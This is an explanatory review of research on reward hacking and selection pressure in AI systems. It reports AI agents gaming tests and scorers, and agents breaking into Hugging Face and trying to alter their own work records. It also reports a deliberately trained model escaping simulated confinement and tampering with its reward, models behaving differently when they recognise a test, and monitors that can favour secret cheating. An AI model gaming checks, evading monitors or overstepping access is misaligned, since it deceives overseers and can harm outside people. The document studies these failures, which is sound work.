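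The first agents were unprofitable in both markets. They got about 37% of answers right, so they lost an average of 215 units per round in the market with fines, where an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the market with a token charge, they wrote about 309 tokens per answer, when an agent could use no more than 100 to break even, and lost 209 units per round.

The researchers ran each market ten times, along with a third condition that had no money at all. These are the averages:

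| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No money, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The token charge made answers shorter and much less accurate, although no rule penalised accuracy. Multiplying large numbers is hard for a language model that doesn't write out its working, so the prompts that saved the most money also produced the most mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens used was 0.82. Lande's equation describes this kind of correlated response.

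The agents couldn't have planned this, because nobody told them the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt. They also had no memory and never learned whether an answer was right. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rules either. Agents whose prompts happened to discourage written working stayed solvent longer, so their prompts became more common. By the end, prompts in this market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In the market with fines, they included "Double-check your calculations".

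The change was also fast. The market with fines replaced an average of 0.74 agents per round, or about 19 over a run, fewer than the 20 it started with. The token market replaced about 50 per run. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. The average agent in the token market was still losing about 60 units per round at the end, so selection for shorter answers probably hadn't finished.

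### What the neutral control adds

Some of these changes might have happened without selection. A language model that rewrites a prompt may tend to add advice about working carefully, whether or not careful agents make more money. This tendency would appear in the second term of the Price equation. To detect it, the researchers used the third condition, in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen parents, so success had no effect on which prompts spread.

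Accuracy in this condition rose from 38% to 67%. The rise wasn't statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they ran (p = 0.117), but with only ten runs, a real effect of this size could easily miss the threshold. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that they can't rule out some bias in how the model rewrites prompts.

If the bias is real, it could explain a good part of the improvement in the market with fines, where accuracy rose by 57 points, compared with 29 without selection. But the comparison may exaggerate the bias, because the neutral populations went through more than twice as many replacements. Final accuracy was also significantly higher with selection (94%) than without it (67%), so selection probably contributed. Token use, 443 against 383, didn't differ significantly, and the researchers don't attribute the longer answers in that market to selection.

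The token market result is stronger. Any bias in the rewriting seems to have pushed towards longer and more accurate answers, so selection had to overcome that bias to bring accuracy down to 10%.

Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's limits. They used one language model and one kind of problem, and adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the instruction for rewriting prompts in a pilot. The two markets differ in both the fines and the token charge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. The agents didn't talk or trade with each other. The researchers describe the design as "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function".

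The study is closer to breeder selection than to ecosystem selection because the researchers set the prices and controlled all the copying. It supports the argument that a breeder can get an unwanted trait by selecting for something else, but it doesn't show that AI is becoming feral.

### Selection doesn't always favour selfishness

Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes that is more directly relevant to Hendrycks's prediction. Language models played a donor game, in which a player can give something up to benefit another player. After each of ten generations, the most successful half of the agents survived. New agents received advice from the survivors and then wrote their own strategies.

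Cooperation declined when the agents used GPT-4o, increased with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and showed no reliable increase with Gemini 1.5. If selection reliably favoured selfishness, cooperation should have declined with all three. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the model's own tendencies. Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral control, so they couldn't rule out that some models tend to write more cooperative strategies each time, whatever selection favours.

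This means that nobody can predict whether a population of AI agents will become selfish just from knowing that it is under selection. It doesn't refute Hendrycks, who allows that cooperation can evolve in some situations.

### One agent adapting, and a model in training

Competition can also change AI systems without any selection between agents. The results can look similar, but they are evidence for different mechanisms.

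Pilgrim and colleagues cite *Evolving Deception* (2026), in which Ying and colleagues had agents bid against each other for contracts. The agents developed ways to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Each agent changed by reflecting on its experience and rewriting its own instructions; losing agents were not replaced with copies of winners. Unlike the silent calculators, these agents could reason about what wins contracts, so the experiment doesn't rule out deliberate strategy as an explanation for the deception.

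*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also concerns adaptation by individual agents. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, credit it with the first empirical evidence that agents can develop unsafe behaviour as they accumulate experience without guidance. An agent's stored experience becomes part of the context for its later decisions, so this can happen in a single agent, without a population.

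In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou changed the models themselves by fine-tuning them, which means training an existing model further to adjust its weights. Pilgrim and colleagues report that agents fine-tuned to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting also showed more harmful behaviour, so the result bears on claim (b), that gradient training has side effects like those of evolution. The competition supplied the training signal, but the agents didn't reproduce.

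| Experiment | What changed | What caused the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Which prompts were common in a population | Bankruptcy removed some agents, and rewritten copies of profitable ones replaced them |
| *Evolving Deception* | An agent's own instructions | The agent rewrote them after reflecting on its experience |
| *Your Agent May Misevolve* | The experience an agent drew on | The agent accumulated it without guidance |
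| *Moloch's Bargain* | A model's weights | Fine-tuning towards audience approval |

Researchers use the word "evolution" for all sorts of gradual change, which obscures these differences. Lin and colleagues, for instance, call an agent "self-evolving" if some signal of success guides its changes, the changes last beyond one session, and the agent decides for itself when and what to change. One agent can meet all three conditions on its own. Lin and colleagues treat changes in a population of interacting agents as a separate category.

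The difference affects how people can regain control. If one agent has learned to exaggerate its abilities, its owner can restore an earlier version of its instructions. In a population under selection, restoring one agent achieves little because the same pressure still acts on all the others, so someone has to change what the market rewards. After harmful fine-tuning, the developer has to retrain the model or go back to older weights.

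The mechanisms can also work together. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, meaning selection among existing models or agents, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later systems inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. For example, an agent might learn to exaggerate and win contracts by doing so, and its owner might then copy its instructions to fifty new agents. Selection would then spread a trait that learning had produced. This would be faster than waiting for random variation to produce the trait, but none of the four experiments tested the combination.

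### What would have to be true in a real market

The risk assessment that Rana and Singh propose is a starting point for deciding whether selection like that in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment could happen in a real market. It would check an AI deployment for five properties:

- Agents can replicate or create new instances autonomously.
- Prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist from one version to the next.
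- Something generates variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging models.
- Rewards, market performance or some other pressure affects which versions survive.
- Agents have access to outside systems, such as browsers, cloud computing or robots.

Pilgrim and colleagues' agents could not replicate themselves, and their only tool submitted an answer. People or ordinary software can do the copying, so a market could select for unwanted traits even when the first and last properties are absent. Those two properties matter more in the ecosystem scenario, where agents might keep reproducing after people try to stop them.

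Heredity is less certain in real markets than in the experiment. The researchers used the same underlying model throughout, so a prompt had much the same effect in round 25 as in round 1. Real companies switch to new models, and a prompt that made an old model careless might have little effect on its replacement. The effects of selection can accumulate only if the trait survives these changes.

The trait must also substantially affect which agents people copy. In the experiment, agents differed only in their prompts, so nothing else could systematically make one more profitable than another. Real products also differ in price, advertising, reputation and existing contracts. If those mostly determine which products survive, the covariance in the Price equation will be small even for a trait that affects profits. Selection will then be slow, and chance may matter more.

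Buyers' ability to notice bad work is probably the most important condition. Agents in the token market earned the same for a wrong answer as for a right one. Pilgrim and colleagues think poor agents are less likely to succeed where buyers verify the work, but note that verification is sometimes impossible and that people often skip it even when it is possible.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much verification might be needed. A hypothetical market could have both the token charge and the fine of 500, with buyers checking only some answers. A thorough agent writes 443 tokens and is wrong 6% of the time, while a terse one writes 160 tokens and is wrong 90% of the time. If buyers check every answer, the thorough agent's costs average 473 units and the terse agent's 610. If they check half, the averages are 458 and 385, so the terse agent does better. The two break even when buyers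 check about two-thirds of answers. A larger fine would lower this proportion, but only for mistakes that buyers can recognise when they check.

Selection also has to outpace deliberate correction. Nobody intervened when accuracy collapsed in the experiment, but a real company that noticed its agents getting nine sums out of ten wrong would rewrite the prompts. Boudry similarly points out that AI developers retrain models that behave deceptively. Correction works best on obvious failures, however. A slight tendency to overstate results could spread through many companies' agents before anyone noticed, particularly if each company saw only its own agents.

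Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools and model merges. Researchers could use these records to check whether agents that overstate their results leave more successors, and whether the trait persists when a company replaces the underlying model. They would also need something like a neutral control, perhaps a sample of prompts that the same system rewrites repeatedly without regard to performance. Otherwise they might mistake a tendency of the rewriting model for an effect of the market.

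## What has been observed in frontier systems trained by gradient descent

The most capable language models of 2026, often called frontier models, are trained by gradient descent and reinforcement learning rather than evolutionary search. Developers and outside evaluators report that these models also exploit flawed scores, and that some behave differently when they identify a situation as a test. These reports suggest that the failures described so far are not unique to evolution. Most of the reports describe what a finished model did, and far fewer investigate why.

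### A score that depends on what counts as cheating

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates.

| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
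|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

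A small example shows why the three methods disagree. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. The first figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the five honestly if it had tried. The second includes five tasks that the model never showed it could solve honestly. Discarding those five gives 60%, but from half as much data. When METR discarded cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and it doesn't consider any of its three estimates robust.

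The Q\*bert agent's record score was misleading in the same way, but that exploit was easy to spot by watching the game. METR has to search for cheating in long records of software work and can correct only for what it finds, so even the 11.3-hour figure may reflect some undetected cheating.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but it says that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect the rate. METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, although METR says OpenAI's review didn't change any of its conclusions.

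### Large differences between models

Other groups have since measured cheating in more models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives figures from the security company Gray Swan, based on 25 test scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) presents early results from a benchmark that Goodhart Labs is still developing.

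| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench | Goodhart Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | – | about 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 11% | about 30% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | – | 39% | – |
| Grok (xAI) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% | – |
| Gemini (Google) | 62.8% (3.8 Flash) | 75% | – |

The cheating rate for Opus 5.5 varies about sevenfold between benchmarks. Oved and colleagues' evolved programs varied from task to task in a similar way. A cheating rate therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model. These groups were looking for cheating, so their figures don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

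Still, Opus 5.5 scored far below the Grok and Gemini models in both the Gray Swan and CheatBench results. All these models were trained by gradient descent, so the optimiser alone can't explain a range from 0.8% to 62.8%. The differences might come from the tasks each company trained on, its safety training, or how well each model recognises a test.

Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help. Digital evolution has no equivalent to such instructions. To stop his creatures from falling over, Karl Sims had to change how he scored them.

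### Agents that reasoned about the scorer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with each other even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

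The agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the data that was supposed to prove success. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained this way, so they looked for ways to fool that second check.

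As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so the first trick would have worked. The OpenAI agents acted on a mistaken belief about the scorer, which they had formed by reading the benchmark's published description. An evolutionary algorithm couldn't have made this mistake, because it would have kept the first trick that earned full marks. The GenProg program that deleted its answer files, for example, spread because of what the scoring code did.

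Language models can therefore start working on an exploit before any score has rewarded it, and the exploit can target a check that doesn't exist. Predicting what they will do requires knowing how they represent the scorer as well as what its code does.

At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own work, and about 7% of the records contained small successful tests of this. When the agents explained why, they said they wanted to fool the automatic scorer and didn't mention fooling people. Some also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that other agents could learn from the result. Selection during the test can't explain this, because the agents weren't reproducing. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. That could explain why they accepted each other's requests,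 but METR didn't investigate it.

An unusual weakness of METR's account is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the records. They used the model because there were over a thousand records, many of them millions of tokens long. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately.

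### From hacking in training to other conduct

METR's investigation didn't cover how training produced this behaviour, but Anthropic has studied that question in its own models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in "environments", each with a task and an automatic way to score it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a disproportionate share of misaligned behaviour comes from environments that allow cheating or can't be solved without it.

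Impossible tasks would cause trouble because a model can succeed at them only by cheating. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a task and cheats successfully in ten of them. If 3,000 honest attempts also succeed, the cheats are a tiny part of what training reinforces, but if the task is impossible, training reinforces only the cheats.

Anthropic ran into this kind of problem in February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that never mentioned one. It also piled on disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training.

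By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped changing them for about a month, rebuilt its review process, and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic then tested what might happen without such precautions by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that models had hacked in training or that reviewers had found hackable. The researchers put this model into simulations based partly on the summer's security incidents, with another language model supplying the results of its actions. The trained model broke out of its simulated confinement and attacked simulated systems, including those of outside companies. It would also tamper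 with its own reward function and give advice on making bioweapons when this would satisfy a grader.

The researchers ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several of Anthropic's public models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the extra training caused the change. But the earlier version had also had less reinforcement learning overall, so a stricter comparison would use a model trained for just as long on repaired versions of the 80 environments.

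Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, quotes the researchers as calling the experiment a "plausible proxy" for real training without their efforts against reward hacking. That seems a little generous, because all 80 of the experiment's environments were hackable, whereas Anthropic's review flagged just over a tenth of the environments in its normal training mix, some of them for other problems. The experiment shows what training only on hackable environments can do, but a developer would also want to know how much harm a small share of them does.

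The experiment also connects the two kinds of failure that the argument from human evolution separates. The environments had flawed scoring, which is the first kind. The model then carried a strong motivation to score well into situations it had never trained in, which looks like the second. Fixing the scoring afterwards would not remove what the model had already learned.

An exploit in digital evolution usually can't spread to other behavior, because a program that, say, sorts lists by returning an empty one has no other behavior to affect. The nearest equivalent to such spread in biology is a correlated response, in which selection on one trait also changes another. In a language model, whether one kind of behavior affects another seems to depend partly on what the situations have in common. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* points out that Anthropic's hacking model behaved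 no worse than the ordinary model in tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. But Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that its answer would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

The same essay contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure computer code. The model began to misbehave on unrelated subjects too, and suggested that a bored user try taking expired medicines, whereas the misconduct in the other experiment mostly stayed with graded tasks. So knowing that a model has learned a bad habit is not enough to predict where else it will misbehave.

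In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but contained no examples of it, and found that this could increase or decrease the models' own reward hacking. This differs from Tierra, where parasites evolved without any descriptions of parasitism to learn from.

Besides repairing environments, Anthropic added some intended to teach good behaviour, and found evidence that these can substantially reduce both reward hacking and the pursuit of reward for its own sake. It also believes its work in the spring is a major reason its public models behaved better than the hacking model. This is plausible, but the public models differed from the hacking model in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that work.

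The precautions didn't prevent serious incidents in which Anthropic's own Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added a test with no permitted solution, to see whether a model stops or looks for an unpermitted one. It also expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

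### Behaviour under test

Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the inputs used in his test. Fable 5.2 also seems to behave better in some tests. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice added a line to the start of the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
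|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This is a tentative result from a couple of days' work, and the added sentence was much more obvious than the clues in most tests. But it suggests that Fable 5.2's low cheating rates may partly reflect its ability to recognise a test. The model also cheated on another task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap. In some solutions that looked honest, the numbers it reported differed slightly from those in its code, in ways that changed what the solution did. On first reading, peralice assumed the automatic grader was wrong to call these cheating.

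Ofria's screening had favoured organisms that stalled, and monitoring during reinforcement learning could similarly favour secret cheating. Suppose that, among many attempts, a model cheats openly ten times and secretly once, and a monitor catches nine of the open cheats and denies them any reward. Training then reinforces one open cheat and one secret one. The monitor has kept most of the cheating from being rewarded, but it has raised the secret share of rewarded cheats from 9% to 50%.

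Mazeika told IT Brew that developers may be accidentally teaching models to evade monitors in this way. Anthropic tries to avoid this problem and says it modified the monitor in its training environments to give models no incentive to evade it.

But a language model doesn't need this history to behave differently in a test. Its training data includes descriptions of tests, and it can infer from a sentence in its prompt that somebody may be checking for cheating. The change in Fable 5.2 doesn't show whether training rewarded concealment or whether the model was better at interpreting the sentence than its predecessor.

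Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network but gave it access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it thinks the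 situation is simulated.

So believing that a situation is a test might lead one model to cheat less and help another justify an attack. Ofria's organisms had no such belief, so their response to the test didn't depend on any interpretation of it.

All this makes improvement hard to recognise. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR says it might worry more if a later model misbehaved far less, since that model could have learned to evade detection. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI already disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the evaluation, though they agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested.

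### Finding the cause

These reports show that reward hacking and sensitivity to tests don't require evolutionary search, but they are much weaker evidence about what causes either one. Mythos 5 may have attacked real targets because flawed environments had rewarded that kind of persistence, because it had learned to treat such exercises as fiction, or because its first attempts failed and it could reach the internet. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and observing the misbehavior doesn't show which ones are.

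Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point with different models in control. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. All the models began in the same situation, so the situation alone can't explain the attack. But the models differ in many ways, so the replays don't show which part of Mythos 5's training was responsible. The other models were also continuing a record that Mythos 5 had written, which may have suited Mythos 5 better.

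The experiment with 80 hackable environments gives better evidence of a cause because Anthropic changed the training itself. It shows that rewarding hacks can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5 or OpenAI's agents. Anthropic says it doesn't believe cheating in training is the only cause of the incidents.

METR wants future investigations to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the bad behaviour, and whether it appeared suddenly. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Lenski and colleagues could answer this kind of question about EQU by reversing a single mutation. The closest equivalent for a frontier model would be to retrain a saved copy without the suspect environments and see whether the behaviour still appears. That would cost far more than rerunning a program in Avida, and would require access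 to the developer's saved copies and training environments.

Even this wouldn't show whether gradient training produces these failures in the same way as evolution does. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same flawed environments, some by reinforcement learning and some by evolution strategies, and compare how often the copies hacked their rewards and how far the habit spread. Qiu and colleagues made the first comparison on a very small scale in their conciseness experiment, and their results suggest that the two methods may differ even in reward hacking, the failure they most obviously share.

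## What the evidence offers for prediction and control

Developers can sometimes predict or prevent a failure without fully explaining its cause. The easiest prediction about reward hacking is that a powerful enough search will find some way to exploit an imperfect score, much as Karl Sims warned. It is much harder to predict which exploit the search will find, when it will become common and how much damage it will do. Most of the recent progress is in predicting when exploits that researchers already know about will become common.

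### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how much damage over-optimisation does. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its scores as the "gold" standard. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its judgements to serve as proxies.

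The researchers optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method moved the model's outputs from the original ones by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

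$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how quickly the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly further optimisation counteracts this. The values differ between the two methods. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at a gain of 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 answers. Generating 60,000 answers would give a higher proxy score but a gold gain of only 1.16.

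Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, where it predicted the results well. But fitting the curve requires gold scores, which developers usually don't have in quantity. The researchers couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, the one developers can see. They also warned that their curves might no longer hold for models that could actively manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

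*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits some methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fits about as well. The true score doesn't always rise and then fall, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overstates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n sampling does no harm. It also describes a 2025 analysis in which the true score could improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. A developer therefore can't assume that the curve has a peak, let alone know where it is.

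Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much extra preference data helps. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion weights, and varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000. This 500-fold increase raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%.

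The formula fitted the results for their smallest proxy very well ($R^2 = 0.992$), but $\ln M$ alone fitted almost as well (0.990). The data therefore support slow growth but don't establish its exact form. Aouad and colleagues didn't use human preferences or train the language model against the proxy, so the result is still some way from a forecast for a real training run.

### Abrupt shifts

Smooth curves are less useful when behaviour changes suddenly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave agents nine flawed proxy rewards in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood sugar control. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks. With five of the proxies, more capable agents did worse on the true reward, and in four of these cases the drop was abrupt.

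In one traffic task, an agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true aim was short commutes, but the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the cars before they could merge.

An example with invented numbers shows why this scored well. Suppose ten cars slow from 20 to 18 metres per second so that another can join at 15. The average speed of all eleven is 17.7. If the eleventh car stops instead, the others stay at 20 and the average rises to 18.2, even though the stopped car never joins them.

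Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends will miss some failures. Checking whether the proxy and the true reward usually agreed wouldn't have helped much either, because they were strongly correlated in most cases. But someone who asked what else could raise the average speed might well have thought of stopping the merging cars. For this kind of failure, listing ways to maximise the score may be more useful than extrapolating a trend.

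Language models can show a similar threshold. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion weights hacked its reward 8% of the time after training, while three base models with 7 to 8 billion weights did so 45 to 50% of the time. A developer who tested only the small model would have greatly underestimated reward hacking in the larger ones.

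One possible warning sign from the same experiment is how far a model has learned to reason about what the evaluator will accept. This measure reached only 0.10 in the small model but 0.60 to 0.65 in the larger ones. It doesn't translate directly into a hacking rate, though, since one model trained to follow instructions had a higher value (0.82) but hacked about as often as the base models (48%).

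### Forecasting when hacking will take over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to forecast hacking before a training run started. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models on LeetCode programming problems, in environments with known loopholes. In one environment, a model could write its own test function and make it accept anything. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

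A model's initial hacking rate wasn't enough to predict the onset, since a model that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach it. So Deng and colleagues built a simulator. For each problem, it stores the probability that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step it does the following:

1. It draws some simulated attempts from these probabilities.
2. It compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same problem.
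3. It adjusts the probabilities, including those for other problems, because a trick learned on one problem can spread.

The researchers estimated the size of these adjustments from ten real runs with a model of 0.6 billion weights. They then predicted the results of eight different training plans for a model of 4 billion weights, with an error of 11.3% in the median onset. Estimates from five real runs of the same plan had a larger error, 23.5%, because runs vary a lot.

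This is probably the best evidence so far that developers can forecast when language models will start reward hacking. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four new orders for the training problems, which delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four orders that were more standard.

Their results also show that putting easy problems first tended to make hacking start sooner, as did making more attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being a hack, for example, 16 attempts include at least one hack 15% of the time, and 64 attempts do so 47% of the time.

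The forecasts are limited because the training plans all drew on the same pool of problems, and the researchers already knew the loopholes and had a detector for them. SimHack therefore predicts when a known hack will take over, but it can't predict new ones. Even among known hacks, the most common at the start may not be the one that spreads. In one environment, programs that were simply wrong but passed the visible tests were fairly common at first, but much rarer programs that hard-coded the expected answers eventually dominated.

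Reward hacking that starts later may still become just as severe. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes an experiment with a deliberately hackable reward. Models that reason before answering exploited it sooner than models that don't, but both eventually hacked it almost as much as possible. Knowing when hacking will start helps only if developers stop or change the training run.

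Other studies suggest looking for hacking first in models trained by reinforcement learning and on harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related DeepSeek models on identical tasks and finds much more hacking in the one trained by reinforcement learning. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of the five models tested hacked more as tasks became harder.

### Problems that digital evolution mostly avoided

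Practitioners of digital evolution have dealt with unwanted results for decades, so the field might offer lessons about control. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) examines its record on five standard problems in AI safety, using the example of an office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | Example | What usually happens in digital evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot reaches its destination but knocks over a vase | The simulated world contains nothing to break |
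| Reward hacking | A robot rewarded for each mess it cleans makes new messes | The experimenter patches the score and tries again |
| Scalable oversight | A robot judged by a quick glance hides messes under a rug | Researchers choose tasks with a cheap score that works |
| Safe exploration | The robot must break a vase to learn not to | Experimenters build safeguards for each robot or task |
| Distributional shift | The robot meets situations that weren't in its training | Researchers often test on the training situations |

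Researchers chose experiments in which most of these problems hardly arose. This was reasonable because they were usually studying something else, but their success therefore offers little guidance for systems that work among people. The main exception is repeatedly repairing the score.

Lehman suggested testing evolutionary algorithms in the AI Safety Gridworlds, simple environments designed to expose safety problems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts the environments for language models. Reward hacking persisted in models with up to 14 billion parameters. Changing the prompts, giving the models more history, or adjusting the training method didn't remove it.

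### Repairing the score

When developers train a language model on human ratings, one way to repair the score is to collect new ratings and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve under simplifying assumptions. If developers cover the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by

$$\beta d \ln k.$$

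Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but by less each time.

Fixing one known fault may achieve little. Reward models often favour long answers, but in the 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms, correcting for length didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Other fixes have also been incomplete. AlphaEvolve's critique agent missed some hacks, and Anthropic's work on its training environments didn't prevent serious incidents.

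### Held-out tests and human judges

Developers can also keep some tests hidden and compare a system's results on them with its results on the visible tests. *SpecBench* (2026) does this for coding agents. Strong and weak models both got nearly perfect scores on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests.

On SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, although even the strongest had some gap. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that more capable agents often did worse on the true reward. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Pan and colleagues trained each agent on a flawed reward, whereas SpecBench compares finished models, and part of its gap may reflect poor programming rather than exploitation. A developer therefore can't predict from general capability whether reward hacking will get better or worse.

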